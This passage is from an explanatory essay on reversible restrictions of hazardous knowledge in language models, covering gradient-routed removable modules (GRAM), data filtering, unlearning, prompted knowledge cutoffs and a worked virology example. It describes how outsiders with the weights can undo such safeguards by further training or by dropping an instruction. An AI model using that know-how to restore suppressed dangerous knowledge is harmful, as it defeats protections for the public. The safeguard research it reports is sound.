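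The harder it is for outsiders to restore a suppressed subject, the more it would cost the developer to restore it when a restriction expires. For a model with 1 billion weights, further training on a few million tokens would cost almost nothing, though a model that then matched an unfiltered one on medical papers might not be as good a doctor's assistant. If resistance keeps growing with size, a large model might need so much further training that the developer would do better to train a second model with the subject included.

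### Putting a subject in a removable part

In December 2025 Shilov and colleagues described a way to keep hazardous knowledge but confine it to a part of the model that the developer can delete. They trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of the weights in every layer for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off for text labelled as something else, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Unlabelled text, which was most of the collection, could change all the weights. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

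The resulting model resisted relearning about as well as a filtered one. It took 350 steps of further training to recover its biology knowledge, compared with 325 or 350 for two filtered models and 50 for a model treated with RMU. Training it took about 5% more computing for the same general ability. The developer could also keep a copy from before the deletion, and so get a restricted and an unrestricted model from one training run.

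The method also works well when some documents are unlabelled. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The training included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved piece, the model's Spanish was only about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on one million. Once the reserved piece held some Spanish from the labelled stories, most of what the model learned from the unlabelled ones went there too. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all of them.

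Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects in July 2026. They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a language model contains a block that transforms the activations. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a smaller module beside it for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is

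h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch that is either 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If the modules cover virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a programming language, the developer can serve a virologist with the switches at (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the public with (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Four modules allow 16 combinations.

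Turning modules on and off separates the subjects only if each module has learned its own subject. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core only some of the time (half, in the main test). Updating the core more often would make the model better at virology, but would leave more virology knowledge in the model after the developer turned the module off. When the model trains on general text, training always updates the core. In a fifth of the batches, it also runs and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without a module running.

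Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. In a test on children's stories, a GRAM model with its module for stories about aliens switched on scored 0.99 on such stories, the same as a filtered model whose training data included them. With a topic's module switched off, the GRAM model scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for a model whose training data had been filtered to remove it. Scores on a removed topic stay above zero because general language skill helps a model predict any text.

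GRAM also performed nearly as well as filtering in the main test, which used the four subjects above and a model of 800 million weights. GRAM needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering needed five. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, GRAM did clearly better, scoring 0.60 on removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). Either method would work better if scientists labelled data as they created it, as the proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels would require.

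In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed subjects more thoroughly as the models grew. The evidence is thin at 2 and 5 billion weights, where Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. The largest GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on the virology it was supposed to keep, which they attributed to its settings.

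Their test of resistance was also modest. They trained every model, whatever its size, on about half a million more tokens for each removed subject, and they expect that an attacker with more text or computing power could recover part of the knowledge, as with filtered models. Half a million tokens was a smaller share of the larger models' training data, so the test itself may account for some of the apparent increase in resistance with size.

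No arrangement of modules can separate subjects that depend on the same facts. For example, blocking a virus from entering cells and making it better at entering them both require knowing how it enters. That knowledge has to go either in the core, where everyone can use it, or in the module, where vaccine designers lose access to it. Roland and colleagues say this limits any such method. They also haven't checked whether the separation remains after the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

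A simpler design did about as well as GRAM in most of the tests. It trains the core without the restricted subjects and then trains a small add-on for each one. Unlike GRAM's modules, the add-ons interfered with one another when several ran at once. But this design, unlike GRAM, would let the developer put off training an add-on until a time-limited restriction ended, so there would be no dangerous module to steal before then.

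### Telling a model to ignore what happened later

The easiest restriction for a developer to apply is an instruction, such as telling a model to answer as if its knowledge ended two years ago. The developer could then delete the instruction after two years. Researchers have studied such instructions for a different reason. To test how well a model would have predicted last year's share prices, they have to stop it from remembering those prices.

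*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) prompted three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, and checked whether their answers changed to fit. This worked for 82.5% of questions about facts, such as who was president, and for 70.0% of questions about words whose meaning had changed. It worked for only 19.2% of questions where later events affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should expect the next Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but may say 2021 because it knows about the pandemic that delayed them. Two models trained to reason before answering succeeded on between 48% and 72% of the indirect questions.

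When a model is told to ignore what it knows about events after a certain date, the wording of the instruction matters more than it should. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that "use only information available before" a date worked better than asking the model to imagine that it was that date, and that the instruction worked better before the question than after it. They also asked leading models about events shortly after the pretended cutoff and counted how often the answers matched what happened.

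| Model | Cutoff 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 42% | 41% |

Some of the matches in the first column may be good forecasts, since a well-informed person can often guess an outcome the day before. Good forecasting can't explain Gemini's results, which hardly improve with distance.

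Ding and colleagues reduced the problem by training small models to criticise answers that used later information. Before this training, one model with 7 billion parameters gave the later answer to 77% of such questions; afterwards, it did so for less than 1%. In its longer summaries, the share of claims that came from after the cutoff fell only from 22% to 14%.

Better instructions also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and recall a few dated facts before answering. They asked one model whether historical events had ever happened, telling it to pretend that its knowledge stopped at a date up to nine years before each event. They used only events whose dates the model knew. The model correctly said no 72% of the time with a plain instruction and about 90% with the two extra steps. Telling models to think step by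 step often made them worse at questions where the later knowledge mattered indirectly, perhaps because it led them to recall the events they were supposed to ignore.

A one-in-ten failure rate may be tolerable in a forecasting test, but not in a restriction on virus design. Nobody in these experiments was trying to extract the later knowledge. An instruction leaves that knowledge in the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the instruction.

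### Resistance and reversibility compared

| Method | Protection if outsiders have the weights | How the developer lifts it | Harmless knowledge at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later knowledge | None | Deletes the instruction | Little |
| Unlearning (RMU) | Weak | Goes back to the original weights | Neighbouring subjects |
| Data filtering | Much stronger, but estimates vary widely | Trains again with the missing text, or opens a database | Whatever the filter deletes by mistake |
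| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | Up to 20 times the relearning cost of filtering, in small models | Trains again, against more resistance | Slightly more than with filtering |
| Removable module (GRAM) | Close to filtering if the developer has deleted the module, none if not | Switches the module on | Whatever depends on the same facts as the subject |

GRAM offers the best combination in theory, because only the developer keeps the module. But it is among the least tested methods, and building it into a leading model would take considerable work. Unlearning can serve a similar purpose in a hosted model, whose users never get the weights, although the developer then has to run two models instead of one.

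### A two-year restriction, worked through

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January 2027 and decides to restrict detailed virology until January 2029, when it expects a new antiviral drug to be widely available. It might arrive at two years using a calculation like the one for the duration of a restriction. The model has a virology module, and the developer wants to offer the model both as a hosted service and as an open-weight download.

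In the hosted service, the developer switches the module off for the public and leaves it on for vetted vaccine researchers. The developer can switch it on for everyone in 2028 if the drug arrives early, or leave it off after 2029 if the drug fails. If a new danger appears in 2030, after the restriction has been lifted, the developer can switch the module off again, though people will keep the answers they already have.

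For the open-weight version, the developer deletes the module and publishes the rest of the model. It can still lift the restriction in 2029 by publishing the module, which anyone can then add to their copy, but it can't take the module back afterward. If it had published the complete model in 2027, as developers have usually done, it could never have restricted the virology knowledge.

Outsiders may also end the open-weight restriction before the developer does, because a single group that restores the knowledge can share its version of the model with everyone. If the chance of this is 30% a year, the restriction has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of lasting two years. The developer can do nothing about it except perhaps publish the module early so that defenders have it too.

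Because of these differences, the same model seldom needs a restriction that is both hard for others to undo and easy for the developer to lift, so choosing a method is easier than it first looked. In a hosted model, resistance to further training matters mainly if someone steals the weights or if the service lets customers train the model, so the developer can put reversibility first. In an open-weight model, resistance matters most. The model has no switch for restoring the knowledge, but the developer can release the missing part, or a newer model, when the restriction expires.

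Developers also replace their models often, so an expiry date has to take the release schedule into account. Suppose this developer releases a new model every January and July, and fixes the training text three months before each release. If it relies on filtering instead of a module, the January 2029 model will still lack virology, because the developer filtered its text in October 2028. The first model with virology will appear in July 2029, six months late, unless someone decides in advance to lift the restriction. A restriction imposed by filtering can therefore end only when a new model is released, and a reviewer has to meet before the training text is fixed.

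By then the developer may well have retired the hosted model of January 2027, so an expiry date attached to that model might never take effect. The list of subjects to filter out lasts longer, because each team can pass it on to the next without asking whether the reasons still hold, much as judges left surveillance orders sealed. The expiry dates therefore belong on the list. Each subject could have its own date and stated reason, and drop out of the filter for the next model unless a reviewer renewed it. Each retraining would then give the developer an occasion to end a restriction or, for a subject like virology, where the danger may last for decades, to explain why it should continue.
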